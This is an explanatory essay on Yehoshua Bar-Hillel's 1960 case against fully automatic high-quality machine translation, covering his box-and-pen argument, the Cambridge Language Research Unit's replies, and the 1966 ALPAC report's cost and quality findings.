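# Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's 1960 case against fully automatic high-quality machine translation

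## What did Bar-Hillel's 1960 report say about machine translation?

Machine translation (MT) is the use of computer programs to translate text from one human language into another. Research began in the late 1940s, and ten years later many people in the field believed that programs would soon translate as well as humans do. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and logician at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, thought this goal was unattainable. *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) reviewed some twenty research groups and urged them to stop trying to do without human editors. Its best-known argument uses the sentence "The box was in the pen", which readers understand because they know roughly how big boxes and pens are. Most of the report, though, discusses what MT research was for, what it cost, and which kind of imperfect output would do the least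 harm.

### The first ten years

The idea that the new electronic computers might translate reached most American researchers through a memorandum that Warren Weaver, an official of the Rockefeller Foundation, sent to acquaintances in July 1949. Some of his ideas were naive, as Weaver (1949) feared in the covering note. One was to treat a Russian text as English in code, which specialists rejected at once, according to John Hutchins's history *The precursors and the pioneers*. But Weaver also proposed that a machine could work out an ambiguous word's meaning from enough of the words around it. A RAND Corporation study soon encouraged that hope, because its human subjects got most of the help they needed from one or two words on either side.

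In May 1951 Bar-Hillel took up the world's first full-time post in MT, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Hutchins, in *Looking back to 1952*, notes that the job was to review the field's prospects, not to do research. In his first review, *The Present State of Research on Mechanical Translation* (1951), Bar-Hillel held that accurate, fully automatic translation was out of reach for the foreseeable future because nobody had a method for a machine to choose among a word's meanings. He repeated this in the opening session of the first MT conference, which he organised at MIT in June 1952 for eighteen participants. He therefore doubted full automation from the start, rather than losing faith in it during the 1950s.

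Other people grew more hopeful about machine translation after Bar-Hillel returned to Jerusalem in July 1953. On 7 January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer in New York translating Russian sentences into English. Hutchins recounts in *The first public demonstration of machine translation* that the story made the front pages of major American newspapers the next day. The program had 250 words and six grammar rules, and its makers had chosen the sentences, but the demonstration helped bring in government money for the next decade.

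*Can Translation Be Mechanized?* (Bar-Hillel, 1954) explained to general readers how a fuller program would work. The machine cuts letters off the end of each word until what is left matches a stem in its dictionary. The ending supplies grammatical information such as case and tense, and the dictionary supplies every English equivalent of the stem. The machine then applies rules of syntax to the grammatical information to eliminate some of the equivalents and put the words into English order.

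For the German sentence *Paul gibt seiner Schwester einen Apfel* ("Paul gives an apple to his sister"), a dictionary lists six candidates for *gibt* (gives, yields, renders, emits, evolves, expresses), two for *Schwester* (sister, nurse) and two for *seiner* (of his, to his). Identifying *seiner* as a dative eliminates "of his", but no grammatical rule can determine whether *Schwester* means sister or nurse. The German is ambiguous here too, and Bar-Hillel wanted the machine to preserve the ambiguity. The number of combinations grows quickly with sentence length, and a 25-word sentence with two equivalents for each word has 2^25 possible renderings, about 33 million.

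### The survey

In October and early November 1958, Bar-Hillel visited almost all the American research centres, with Seattle the only serious omission. He reported orally to government and military agencies on 13 November and in writing to the US Office of Naval Research the following February. *Report on the State of Machine Translation in the United States* (Bar-Hillel 1959) covered American and British work. The 1960 version, published in the first volume of the yearbook *Advances in Computers*, added the Soviet groups, whose work he knew only from English translations and colleagues' reports. He reprinted the appendix containing the box sentence in his 1964 collection, *Language and Information*.

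Bar-Hillel estimated that in June 1952, machine translation research worldwide amounted to about three full-time workers and ten thousand dollars a year. By the end of 1958, it had grown to the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time workers and three million dollars a year. The later figures are uncertain, and his table marks both the American and the Soviet halves of the money as pure guesses. Hutchins notes that hardly any project had been doing full-scale research for more than two years when Bar-Hillel assessed the field.

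### Fully automatic high-quality translation

Bar-Hillel attacked the goal of what he called "fully automatic, high quality translation", or FAHQT. "Fully automatic" means that no person edits the text before or after the machine translates it. "High quality" means as good as the work of an average qualified translator. He granted that such a translator makes mistakes and that even a poor program will avoid some of them, but he was comparing their average quality.

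Bar-Hillel argued that machine translation could not be both fully automatic and high quality. Early programs had produced rough output that an expert reader could use, and many researchers inferred that high-quality output was close. Bar-Hillel thought they had solved many problems, but only the easy ones. One of the hard problems was lexical ambiguity, where a word has several meanings and the translator must choose among them. A human translator often chooses by knowing something about the world rather than about either language, and nobody knew how to build a machine with such knowledge or program it to use that knowledge intelligently. A program working alone would therefore get some of these words wrong, or leave them ambiguous, where a human translator would not. A person could restore the quality by settling the doubtful cases, but the machine would then be only an aid to translation.

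The report makes its claim more strongly in some places than in others. Near the beginning, Bar-Hillel declares fully automatic high-quality translation (FAHQT) unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether". In the conclusion, he writes only that no one knows "at present" how to build machines that can do it. The reasoning in the main text supports the weaker claim, and he refers the reader to the appendix for the stronger one. Hutchins believes that Bar-Hillel left the wording of his criticisms unchanged between the 1959 and 1960 versions, but the early passage did change. In 1959 it promised a proof of "non-feasibility" and did not include the phrase "not only in the near future but altogether".

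Bar-Hillel also saw grammar as an obstacle, and here he retracted his own earlier hopes. He had invented a mechanical test of sentence structure in which every word has a category symbol. A name such as "John" is an *n*, and "slept" is an *n\s*, which combines with an *n* on its left to form a sentence, *s*. The machine cancels neighbouring symbols (*n* followed by *n\s* gives *s*), and if a single *s* remains, the words form a sentence. He now found that the method scaled badly. "Paul thought that John slept soundly" gives 36 starting lines of symbols once the dictionary lists a few of the categories each word can have, and a thirty-word sentence might take trillions of operations. Ordinary sentences such as "He looked it up" also did not fit the scheme. He credited the linguist Noam Chomsky with showing why, and thought that Chomsky's richer account of grammar made the task look harder,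 though it might eventually help.

A Georgetown team led by Ariadne Lukjanow claimed to have nearly achieved fully automatic high-quality translation. It was translating Russian chemistry texts with a method that sorted the Russian words of its sample into some 300 classes of meaning. Bar-Hillel said the team could test its claim by letting outsiders choose a large and varied body of texts and comparing the output with a qualified translator's, or by publishing the program. The team had done neither. In a recent demonstration it had mostly used material it had prepared in advance, and when the machine received a text that had not been fully prepared, the output was far from high quality and occasionally ungrammatical. Bar-Hillel offered a wager of sorts that within a week of the program's publication, anyone who took the trouble could find a Russian sentence in a chemical text that it would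 mistranslate or leave ambiguous.

Bar-Hillel's evidence on this was thin. He had not attended the demonstration, his Russian was limited, and he relied on someone else's comparison of the output with the original. But the tests he asked for were reasonable, and the burden of proof was on the team making the claim. He was also ready to believe that the team had found sound techniques for translating chemistry texts with a human editor's help.

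### Which compromise?

If machine translation cannot be both fully automatic and high quality, one of the two has to be given up. Bar-Hillel thought a crude automatic translation could serve readers who need the gist of a document quickly, for instance in a military operation. For readers who need a reliable text, such as scientists, he wanted to give up full automation.

Bar-Hillel objected to a compromise that gave up reliability but still produced what looked like a finished translation. Its defenders reasoned that if a machine could not always be right, people might accept smooth, complete text that was right "95%" of the time, a figure that was a trade slogan rather than a measurement. A program could produce such text by printing the most frequent equivalent whenever its rules could not determine a word's meaning, or by using grammar rules that hold in most cases. Bar-Hillel called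 the result low quality "in a misleading and soothing disguise". Because the faulty sentences read as well as the correct ones, readers have little to tell them which to distrust and may act on a mistake. Gibberish is less dangerous because anyone can see that it needs attention.

Bar-Hillel had been giving this warning since the 1952 conference, where he applied it to idioms translated word for word. Hutchins remarks that editors later found the danger smaller than Bar-Hillel had imagined. Their experience is more reassuring about texts that an editor checks than about texts whose readers have only the translation, and Bar-Hillel had those readers in mind in 1960. He gave no figures for how often they would be misled.

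Bar-Hillel proposed instead that the machine work with a post-editor, a person who corrects or completes its output. Where the program cannot determine the right translation, it should print the alternatives and let the post-editor choose, even if the page looks ugly. Where it prints a single grammatical sentence, that sentence should be about as trustworthy as a qualified translator's. He thought experiments should determine how much to leave to the post-editor, since too many alternatives would only confuse. He expected the machine's share of the work to grow as machine time became cheaper and human time more expensive, but saw no good reason to expect the machine to do all of it.

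Bar-Hillel compared the costs of human and machine translation and found that machines were not yet cheaper. Human translation from Russian cost one to three cents a word in the United States. Punching the Russian text onto cards might cost half a cent a word, so he stressed the need for a machine that could read print. At Harvard, a UNIVAC II computer produced word-by-word translations at about 25 words a minute, several times faster than a person, but its time cost a hundred times as much as a translator's. The Harvard researchers also thought that scientists with excellent Russian would find the output a hindrance. Bar-Hillel expected better programs and cheaper machines to make machine translation competitive, but admitted that this belief was "somewhat irrational".

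Bar-Hillel was also too hopeful in thinking that a post-editor might eventually need to know only one of the two languages, usually the language of the translation. Hutchins judges this a mistake, at least where quality matters, because the editor must be able to check what the original meant.

### Statistics and starting from scratch

Bar-Hillel distrusted both the "95%" approach and the word counts behind it. Even if the counts were reliable, he did not want a machine to choose a meaning because it was the most common one. The post-editor could use the frequencies as a hint, if someone could collect them cheaply. He had similarly argued in the 1951 survey that 10,000 well-chosen German words would cover more than 90 percent of an average text, but that the missing words would be the rare ones, which are the hardest to guess and tend to carry the most information.

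Several groups, especially RAND's, followed what they called the "empirical approach". They distrusted existing grammars and dictionaries, so they worked out a dictionary and rules by hand from a sample of about 30,000 words of Russian, tested these on a fresh sample, corrected them, and repeated the process. Bar-Hillel thought this wasteful, because existing grammars already rested on far more text than any research group could read. "Russian is not Kwakiutl", he wrote, meaning that linguists had no need to treat a language with a great written literature as though no one had described it before. He also thought it poor scientific method, because the test of a rule is whether it survives the hardest counterexample anyone can invent, wherever the rule came from. A report that he attributed to the RAND circle dismissed invented counterexamples unless they turned up in real texts. The disagreement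 matters for his own case, since "The box was in the pen" is an invented example.

He was just as critical of plans for an interlingua, an intermediate language through which all translation would pass. Its supporters argued that it would require fewer programs. Direct translation among *n* languages takes *n*(*n* − 1) programs, while an interlingua takes only 2*n*, so ten languages would need 20 programs instead of 90. Bar-Hillel repeated a reply from a book by the British researcher Andrew Booth and two associates, who pointed out that using one of the ten languages as the intermediary reduces the number to 2(*n* − 1), or 18. An intermediary does reduce the number of programs, but that is no reason to construct an artificial language.

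Bar-Hillel's report criticized the goal of fully automatic high-quality translation (FAHQT), not machine translation as a whole. He objected mainly to people pursuing that goal when they had promised their sponsors something practical. He thought it was also reasonable to keep working towards FAHQT for what it might teach about language, as the MIT group was doing, as long as nobody presented this work as a short cut to a practical product. He praised Ida Rhodes of the National Bureau of Standards, who was building an efficient program without claiming it would be fully automatic. He expected that, if the groups pooled their knowledge, translation centres combining machines with human editors could be operating within three to five years.

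## How does the box-and-pen argument work, and how did its first critics answer?

*A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, a six-page appendix to Bar-Hillel's report, argues that fully automatic high-quality translation (FAHQT) is unattainable (Bar-Hillel, 1960). It starts from a four-sentence story in which Little John looks for his toy box and after a while finds it, which makes him very happy. The third sentence of the story is "The box was in the pen."

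For simplicity, Bar-Hillel assumed that "pen" has only two meanings, a writing tool and an enclosure where small children play. Anyone with enough English understands it as the enclosure in his example, "The box was in the pen." He claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to do the same. The machine has to determine which meaning is intended before it can choose an equivalent in a language such as French or Russian, unless that language has one word for both things, which he thought extremely unlikely.

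Bar-Hillel argues that readers choose correctly because they know roughly how big writing pens, toy boxes and playpens are. A toy box fits into a playpen but not into a writing pen. No dictionary or program of the time gave a machine this information. A table of sizes would not be quite enough, because a box could be inside a writing pen in a fairy tale or a dream. Readers also have to judge that the circumstances are ordinary, which the surrounding text helps them do.

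Bar-Hillel used the example against Weaver's idea of using the surrounding words to resolve ambiguity. Weaver had reasoned that a word in the middle of a book is unambiguous to someone who has read the whole book. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true only of intelligent readers, for whom the author wrote the book. Authors leave out what they expect such readers to know, so a machine could store every word of the book and still have no information about the size of a playpen. The RAND study that had encouraged Weaver's followers does not answer this objection, because its subjects were people. Bar-Hillel's reply refutes the idea that more text is always enough, but more text can still help, since an earlier page might use the word "playpen".

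*The Future of Machine Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1962), an article for the *Times Literary Supplement*, used an example closer to the scientific papers that most MT groups worked on, the phrase "slow neutrons and protons". In English, "slow" can describe the neutrons alone or both kinds of particle. This ambiguity is in the syntax, so a better dictionary would not remove it. A translator into French may have to decide which is meant, because French adjectives normally follow the noun and *neutrons lents et protons* makes only the neutrons slow. A physicist can usually tell from background knowledge what the author meant, though Bar-Hillel conceded that even experts sometimes cannot. He thought a machine could only leave the ambiguity in place or apply a mechanical rule that would often be wrong.

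### The universal encyclopedia

When Bar-Hillel tried the argument on colleagues, they first asked why programmers couldn't give the machine the missing knowledge. He answered that the machine would then need a "universal encyclopedia" as well as a dictionary, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". Translating the box sentence requires knowing only the rough sizes of three things, but the next sentence might depend on any other fact that people know, and a programmer cannot tell in advance which one.

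He added that the number of facts people know is in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer these facts when they need them, in this case instantly, rather than storing them all in memory.

The chair example shows that a machine would need some means of inference as well as an encyclopedia, but not that its task is infinite. A program that stores the number eight and can compare numbers doesn't need a list of all the numbers above it, and computers could already compare numbers well. The hard part is drawing the useful inference at the right moment and ignoring the endless useless ones. Bar-Hillel recognized this difficulty. He granted that a machine might make the same inferences as a person, but objected that there was "no serious proposal" for getting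 it to make them under the same circumstances as an intelligent person.

Bar-Hillel knew of one proposal for programs that could reason about everyday matters. The computer scientist John McCarthy had presented *Programs with Common Sense* (1959) at a 1958 conference in Teddington, England. It proposed storing information in a computer's memory as statements of logic that programs could reason with. In the printed *Discussion of the Paper*, Bar-Hillel said that it belonged in the "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". He may have been right that McCarthy's plan was not ready to use, but the plan showed that it was at least possible to imagine how such a program might work.

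### The "80% fallacy"

The rest of the appendix is about the methods MT groups were using to choose among a word's meanings. One was to compile a dictionary for a single field, such as chemistry, and list only the meaning each word has in that field. Bar-Hillel worried about this method because it worked so well. If a Russian word in a chemistry paper nearly always has one English equivalent, the program will print that equivalent in the exceptional case too. The translation will be wrong but still make sense, so a post-editor may have no chance to notice the error.

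The other method was to look at neighbouring words. Bar-Hillel called it very powerful, but thought his colleagues misjudged how much ambiguity it left unresolved. If each word in a twenty-word Russian sentence has two possible English renderings, the sentence has 2^20 versions, or about a million. He gave this figure in 1959. In 1960 he allowed for seven or eight words with only one rendering and reduced the total to a few tens of thousands. If a program determines the right rendering of sixteen words and leaves three possibilities for each of the other four, 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 versions remain.

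Even after the number of possible versions falls from a million to 81, one word in five is still undecided, and the program's methods have already failed on these words. Bar-Hillel estimated that no existing method could leave fewer than five or six undecided words in such a sentence without serious risk to the quality of the translation. Six words with three renderings each would produce 729 versions.

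He compared this to what earlier writers had called the "80% fallacy", the expectation that the last 20% of a job will take a quarter of the effort already spent on the first 80%. Bar-Hillel expected the last 20% to take many times as much, with a few percent "beyond the reach of every conceivable effort". He had no measurements, and said he was stating his estimate of five or six words "rather dogmatically". His point about counting versions is arithmetic and doesn't depend on measurements, but the appendix supports his prediction about the last few percent only with the argument about the box.

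### Is it a demonstration?

Fully automatic high-quality translation (FAHQT) required only the average quality of a qualified translator's work. One sentence like "The box was in the pen" therefore doesn't rule it out, though it is enough to refute the claim that a program never makes mistakes. A program that mistranslated "pen" every time it meant a playpen could still meet the standard if that meaning were rare and the program made fewer mistakes than the translator elsewhere.

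The argument therefore depends on how common such sentences are, and Bar-Hillel admitted that he had "no idea". He was ready to believe that a whole article might contain none, but he concluded that as long as they sometimes occur, anyone who promises translations of human quality will have to employ a post-editor. This test is stricter than his own definition, and he gave no reason for the change.

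In the appendix, as in the main text, Bar-Hillel is inconsistent about how strong his claim is. He rules out FAHQT only for "the foreseeable future", but also says that no *imaginable* program could choose the right meaning of "pen". His evidence is that existing dictionaries and programs did not include the necessary knowledge and that nobody had seriously proposed a way to supply it. Both points describe research around 1960. He did not try to show that every possible proposal must fail, which the stronger conclusion requires.

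Bar-Hillel's own report suggests an objection to his argument, since a program that learns is also an imaginable program. In its pages on the MIT group, he wrote that machines whose programs do not enable them to learn would never consistently produce high-quality translations, and he expected the group to end up studying machines that do learn. In July 1962 he tried to answer this objection in *Four Lectures on Algebraic Linguistics and Machine Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1962) by extending his verdict to learning machines, though only those of known or foreseeable types.

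The box sentence is good evidence that translators sometimes need knowledge of the world. The encyclopedia passage gives a reason to doubt that anyone could write all of this knowledge down for a machine. Neither shows that a machine could never acquire it.

### The Cambridge replies

Bar-Hillel wrote the first version of the appendix, *A Demonstration of the Non-Feasibility of Fully-Automatic High-Quality Machine Translation*, to read at a conference in Paris in June 1959. In it he challenged the experts in the audience to show him where he was wrong. The selection committee rejected the paper, but he had also attached it to his February 1959 report, and the Cambridge Language Research Unit answered it in May. The philosopher Margaret Masterman directed this group, whose thesaurus method was one of Bar-Hillel's targets. He had called the group "highly speculative" and admitted that, after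 many hours of talking with its members, he still did not understand what they meant by a thesaurus.

Some replies were about the report as a whole. May (1959), in *Preliminary Memorandum Written from the Administration Point of View*, found many of the criticisms bad-tempered and thought it unfortunate that the director of one research group should be judging the others. Spärck Jones (1959), in *Note on the Inappropriateness of the Division Made by Bar-Hillel*, raised a more substantial objection, which concerned the plan to hand the post-editor's work to the machine step by step. Spärck Jones thought each step would probably force designers to reorganise what the machine already did, and that they would need much the same theory as for full automation. This objection doesn't address the box argument, but it is a good reason to doubt that the partnership would be as easy to build as Bar-Hillel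 implied.

Masterman replied to the argument itself. Masterman (1959), in *Fictitious Sentences in Language*, called "The box was in the pen" a trick sentence, which Bar-Hillel had made by reversing a common one, "The pen was in the box". He had done the same with "The inkstand was in the pen", and in a discussion in Washington with "The book was in the table". She thought that a fair counterexample would have to meet four conditions:

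- It comes from a real text. No logician has made it up, least of all one who is not writing in his native language.
- At least a page of the original text accompanies it.
- People can understand and translate it.
- It exposes an inconsistency in the method of translation and not just a gap. A method that handles the ordinary sentence correctly must, for that very reason, mishandle the odd one.

Bar-Hillel did not know how often machines fail, and real texts would have been the right place to find out. But an invented sentence is enough to show that a method has a limit, provided people understand the sentence. Masterman could find no natural example of a reversed sentence, but she did find natural sentences with unusual word order and missing words that she believed would defeat any existing program, including her own unit's program for analysing sentences.

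Masterman's example was the opening of Caesar's *Gallic War*. In *A Possible Counter-Example to F.A.H.Q.M.T.?* (Masterman, 1959), she reported that a rough thesaurus made for the passage had done surprisingly well on it. She then tried to translate the first sentence with a full thesaurus, but gave up because of the "crushing labour" of preparing the entries. The entry for "in" alone had 200 headings and took her more than six weeks of part-time work. She was defending full automation, but her experience gives some support to Bar-Hillel's doubts about writing down everything a machine would need.

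Masterman thought the real disagreement was philosophical. As she saw it, Bar-Hillel followed the logician Rudolf Carnap and treated English as a calculus, in which a reversed sentence is as legitimate as the original. She wanted to study language as people speak it, and she took from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work the idea that the basic unit of language is a word in a context. In her view, a new kind of sentence becomes part of normal English only when the text around it prepares the listener. She objected that Bar-Hillel's sentence about the box lacked this preparation and was therefore "fictitious".

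The contrast may be fair to Bar-Hillel's work on grammar, but the box argument does not depend on treating English as a calculus. He argued that formal rules about words are not enough to understand English, and a follower of Wittgenstein could easily agree.

To show how earlier text can indicate the meaning of "pen", Masterman wrote a longer story in the style of a child psychiatrist's lecture. John's mother puts his box in the "play-pen", John decides that things go in pens, and he soon puts the inkstand there too. A program could list the most frequent words and phrases, find "play-pen" and "in the pen" among them, and keep the meaning that "in the pen" has when it first occurs. Her advice was to "turn your machine not into a mathematician, but into a sociologist". The procedure might well work on this story, but Masterman had added the word "play-pen", and Bar-Hillel's readers could understand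 his example without it.

Ellis (1959), another member of the unit, tested whether people understood the sentence. In *Human Translateability Test*, Ellis read "The box was in the pen" and "The inkstand was in the pen" aloud to four British and four American listeners. The sentences baffled them. One asked whether "pen" meant a pig-pen, and another said, "An inkstand can't possibly be in a pen." Ellis then read them the whole story of Little John, and all eight said that "pen" meant a playpen. In the discussion afterwards, someone remarked that a boy old enough for a toy box would be too old for a playpen. Another point raised was that the pen could be a pig-pen if John lived on a farm.

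Ellis concluded that the story was not a fair test, but the result supports Bar-Hillel more than that conclusion suggests. He had claimed only that people understand the sentence in its context, and all eight listeners did. The one who protested about the inkstand was even using knowledge of size. But the test, though small and informal, also suggests a weakness in his explanation. The listeners already knew how big boxes and pens are, but they also needed the child and the toy to think of a playpen. A program might connect "toy" with "playpen" without any information about size, so the story tests world knowledge less purely than Bar-Hillel supposed.

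### The inkstand and the ink

The thesaurus method used the headings of *Roget's Thesaurus*, each of which covers a group of related words. In *The Thesaurus in Syntax and Semantics*, Masterman (1957) had reported limited success in using these headings to improve word-for-word translations from Italian. Each word had a card punched with holes for its headings. The researchers compared cards to find the headings that a word shared with other words in the text, and used these as clues to its meaning.

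In a note to the 1959 version, Bar-Hillel objected that a thesaurus method that correctly gave the French *plume* (a writing pen) for "The pen was in the inkstand" would wrongly give *plume* for "The inkstand was in the pen" as well. Wordley (1959), in *Establishing the Contextual Meaning of Words*, checked this with the unit's cards, with both sentences in the present tense. "Pen" had eight headings, "in" had 29 and "inkstand" had three. They overlapped as follows:

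| Words | Shared headings |
|---|---|
| pen and in | Inclosure, Restraint, Prison |
| pen and inkstand | Writing, Book |
| in and inkstand | Receptacle |

If the method compares every word with every other, both sentences give both meanings of "pen". Wordley therefore divided each sentence into grammatical groups and compared a word only with its immediate partners in the grouping. The second sentence becomes:

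(the inkstand) (is (in (the pen)))

"In" is now the only partner of "pen" with headings to compare. The two words share the headings Inclosure, Restraint and Prison, which gives "pen" its correct meaning, an enclosure. In "The pen is in the inkstand", "pen" has no such partner and keeps all its meanings. Wordley expected the surrounding text to be about writing, which would select the meaning "writing tool". When the grouping and the surrounding text indicate different meanings, the method uses the one indicated by the grouping.

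This answers Bar-Hillel's objection about the inkstand, but a small change to the sentence makes the method fail. The following test is the present author's own and uses only Wordley's headings and rules. "The ink is in the pen" has the same structure:

(the ink) (is (in (the pen)))

The method again pairs "pen" with "in", which shares the same three headings, and selects the meaning "enclosure", which is wrong this time. A whole page about writing would not correct the mistake, because the grouping takes precedence. The method selects "enclosure" for any sentence with this structure that ends in "in the pen", whatever the pen contains. It therefore gets Little John's toy box right without using any information about boxes.

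A programmer could add an exception for ink, but would then need others for cartridges and springs. Bar-Hillel had predicted this when he wrote that a program could handle his sentence only by "a completely arbitrary and ad hoc procedure" that would fail on the next example. Ink and inkstands both relate to writing, and the two sentences have the same grammar. People can tell the sentences apart because they know that ink fits inside a writing pen and an inkstand does not.

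## What part did the argument play in the ALPAC report and in Dreyfus's critique of AI?

In 1966 a committee, ALPAC, told the US government that machine translation was poor, expensive and unnecessary, and most American funding for it soon ended. Bar-Hillel had criticized the same research six years earlier, but the committee did not use his argument. It considered whether machine translation was worth paying for, and left open what programs might one day do. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used the argument in a general critique of artificial intelligence (AI), and thought Bar-Hillel had not taken it far enough.

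### The committee's findings

The Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation were paying for most of the research, and in October 1963 they asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The Academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC, which first met in April 1964 under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Its other members included the psychologist John Carroll and two former MT researchers, David Hays and Anthony Oettinger. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, notes that Hays and Oettinger had become disillusioned with the field's progress.

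The committee thought the agencies could justify the spending either as science or as a way to get cheaper or better translations. Most of the money had gone to the practical aim, so the committee judged the work mainly by that. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) therefore begins with human translators, and finds too many of them for the work available. About 500 were registered with the US Employment Service in Washington, which had no requests for a full-time translator. The Joint Publications Research Service (JPRS), a government translation office, had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. The committee also noted that scientists could learn to read Russian in their own field in 200 hours or less.

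For speed and cost, the committee looked at the Air Force's Foreign Technology Division in Ohio. Since February 1964 the division had been running roughly the partnership of machine and post-editor that Bar-Hillel recommended, within the three to five years he had predicted. But the partnership was not cheap:

| Method | Cost per 1,000 Russian words |
|---|---|
| The division's own translators | $40 |
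| Machine and post-editors | $36 |
| Outside contractors | $33 |
| JPRS | $21.60 |

The figure for machine translation leaves out overheads and equipment costs. A document took an average of 109 days to pass through the system, while JPRS guaranteed 50 pages in 15 days.

The committee also gave 23 translators one Russian passage to translate and a machine translation of another to post-edit. They averaged 8.7 words a minute at both tasks. Post-editing slowed the four fastest translators by 34% and sped up the four slowest by 37%. Only one translator could post-edit while rarely looking at the Russian, which is further evidence against Bar-Hillel's hope that a post-editor might need only one language.

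Many of the translators complained about the number of alternatives the machine printed. The same problem appears in one of ALPAC's samples, from another system, where a list of plants includes "onion/bow" because the Russian word for "onion" also means "bow". Any reader can tell that "onion" is meant, but the program also repeatedly printed "on/in/at/to" for a single preposition. Bar-Hillel had warned of this when he proposed printing alternatives.

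### Carroll's experiment

The committee had no reliable way to measure quality, so Carroll devised one. In *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations*, Carroll (1966) compared three human and three machine translations of a Russian book about machines and thought. He drew 36 sentences at random from each of four passages, so each rater judged 144 sentences, in shuffled order. No rater saw two translations of the same sentence. Eighteen raters were Harvard undergraduates who knew no Russian, and another eighteen could read scientific Russian.

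The raters first scored each sentence for intelligibility, from 1 (hopeless) to 9 (perfectly clear). They then read the original, or a careful English version of it, and scored how much it added to what they had understood from the translation. If it added a lot, the translation was unfaithful. The undergraduates' average scores for intelligibility were 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36 for the human translations and 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73 for the machine ones. A score of 5 meant a reader could get the general idea only after considerable study. But some machine-translated sentences scored higher than some human ones.

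On average, the less intelligible translations were also less faithful. Bar-Hillel was worried about the exceptions, such as a sentence that reads well but translates "pen" in the wrong sense. Carroll found only a few sentences whose intelligibility and fidelity scores diverged. This is mildly reassuring about the programs of 1964, whose bad sentences were mostly easy to recognize. It is weak evidence about better programs, which might make fewer mistakes but ones that are harder to notice.

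An IBM study that ALPAC reprinted comes closer to Bar-Hillel's subject. IBM counted the corrections that post-editors made to four machine-translated articles, which totaled about 5,700 words. Multiple meanings and ambiguities accounted for 458 corrections, or about one for every twelve words. Lexical ambiguity was clearly a large practical problem, but IBM did not separate the cases that a better dictionary or grammar could have resolved from those that required world knowledge. We therefore cannot tell from the study how common sentences like "The box was in the pen" are.

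### Was it Bar-Hillel's case?

ALPAC does not mention Bar-Hillel or his box-and-pen example in its discussion of machine translation. The committee defined machine translation as useful translation without human editing, and concluded that for general scientific text there had been none and "none is in immediate prospect". It thought a sudden breakthrough very unlikely, but did not call one impossible.

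The passage in the ALPAC report closest to Bar-Hillel's argument is a quotation from Victor Yngve, who led the MIT group. Yngve had written in 1964 that the field had hit a "semantic barrier", and that machines would translate adequately only when they could understand the text. Bar-Hillel would have agreed with this, but Yngve also told the committee he was convinced that fully automatic translation would be feasible and economical some day. The committee approved of continuing the research as science, and objected only to pursuing it for the sake of better practical translation.

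Either case could therefore have failed without the other. A shortage of translators or much cheaper computers would have weakened the committee's case but not Bar-Hillel's. If someone had written a program that reliably understood sentences like the one about the box, Bar-Hillel would have been wrong, but the committee could still have said that it cost too much.

### Two estimates of cost

Bar-Hillel also made an economic case in his 1962 article for the *Times Literary Supplement*. He imagined a page of a Russian scientific paper that a hundred scientists want to read. A human translator spends about two hours on it and charges two pounds. A machine takes about a minute and, he assumed, costs the same. Each scientist needs six minutes to read the human translation and twelve to read the machine's, so using the machine saves about two hours of translation but adds ten hours of reading in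 total.

He called the calculation very rough. It also favored the machine, since one report had estimated that machine output took four times as long to read. By his figures, each reader loses six minutes, so the machine saves time overall only if fewer than twenty people read the page. He added that even machine translation with post-editing was not yet economical, and would not be soon unless researchers gave it more of the thought they were giving to full automation.

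ALPAC turned the same idea into an equation. The saving per 1,000 words from using unedited machine output is

S = C_H − C_M − WN(T_M − T_H)

where C_H and C_M are the costs of human and machine translation, W is a reader's hourly pay, N is the number of readers, and T_M and T_H are the hours each reader needs for the two versions. The committee used $21.60 for the human translation, $7.63 for the machine's, $10 an hour for the reader, and reading times of 0.16 and 0.08 hours. The machine saves $13.97 on production and then loses 80 cents for every reader, so it stops being worthwhile between the 17th reader and the 18th.

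This is close to the twenty readers implied by Bar-Hillel's figures, partly because both calculations assume that machine output takes twice as long to read. The committee got its doubling from Carroll's experiment, where people timed themselves reading and scoring isolated sentences. In another test it cited, by the American Institutes for Research, readers of unedited output were only 21% slower. Using that figure raises the break-even point to about 83 readers. This estimate is too favorable to machine translation, because the same readers also understood 25 to 29% less, but it shows how much the result depends on the uncertain figure for reading time.

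The number of readers is also uncertain. The committee pointed out that one agency made 175 copies of most of its translations, and calculated a loss of $127.03 per 1,000 words for 175 readers. It thus counted one reader per copy, though it suspected that many translations went unread.

### Objections and effects

Hutchins agrees with the committee that the output was poor, but objects to several parts of its case. The committee considered only the US government's need for translations from Russian, and ignored business needs and other languages. It printed recent translations of an ordinary scientific article beside sentences from the 1954 Georgetown demonstration and remarked that the older ones were more readable, although the 1954 program had been built to translate only those sentences. The committee's figure of $20 million spent in ten years also includes work that had little to do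 with MT, and Hutchins thinks $12 or $13 million is more accurate.

Three Soviet researchers, Kulagina, Mel'chuk and Rozentsveyg, objected to the committee's reasoning. Lehmann and Stachowitz, in *Feasibility Study on Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, quote their reply that a lack of practical results was a reason for more research, since the basic problems had to be solved first. This is a fair defence of the science, but it does not help a sponsor who wants translations now. The Soviet researchers' own forecast of a high-quality system within about five years had little to support it.

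The committee also discussed waiting time but left it out of its equation. According to Lehmann and Stachowitz, scientists at the European nuclear agency EURATOM could get a machine translation overnight or a human one within two weeks, and they always asked for the machine translation. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, individual scientists ordered machine translations for themselves. With a single reader, the committee's equation gives a saving of $13.17 per 1,000 words.

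The committee recommended funding both computational linguistics as a science and practical ways to make human translation faster, cheaper and better, including machine aids. Pierce later suggested $2.5 to $3 million a year for computational linguistics, because of a fear that readers of the report would cut its funding as well.

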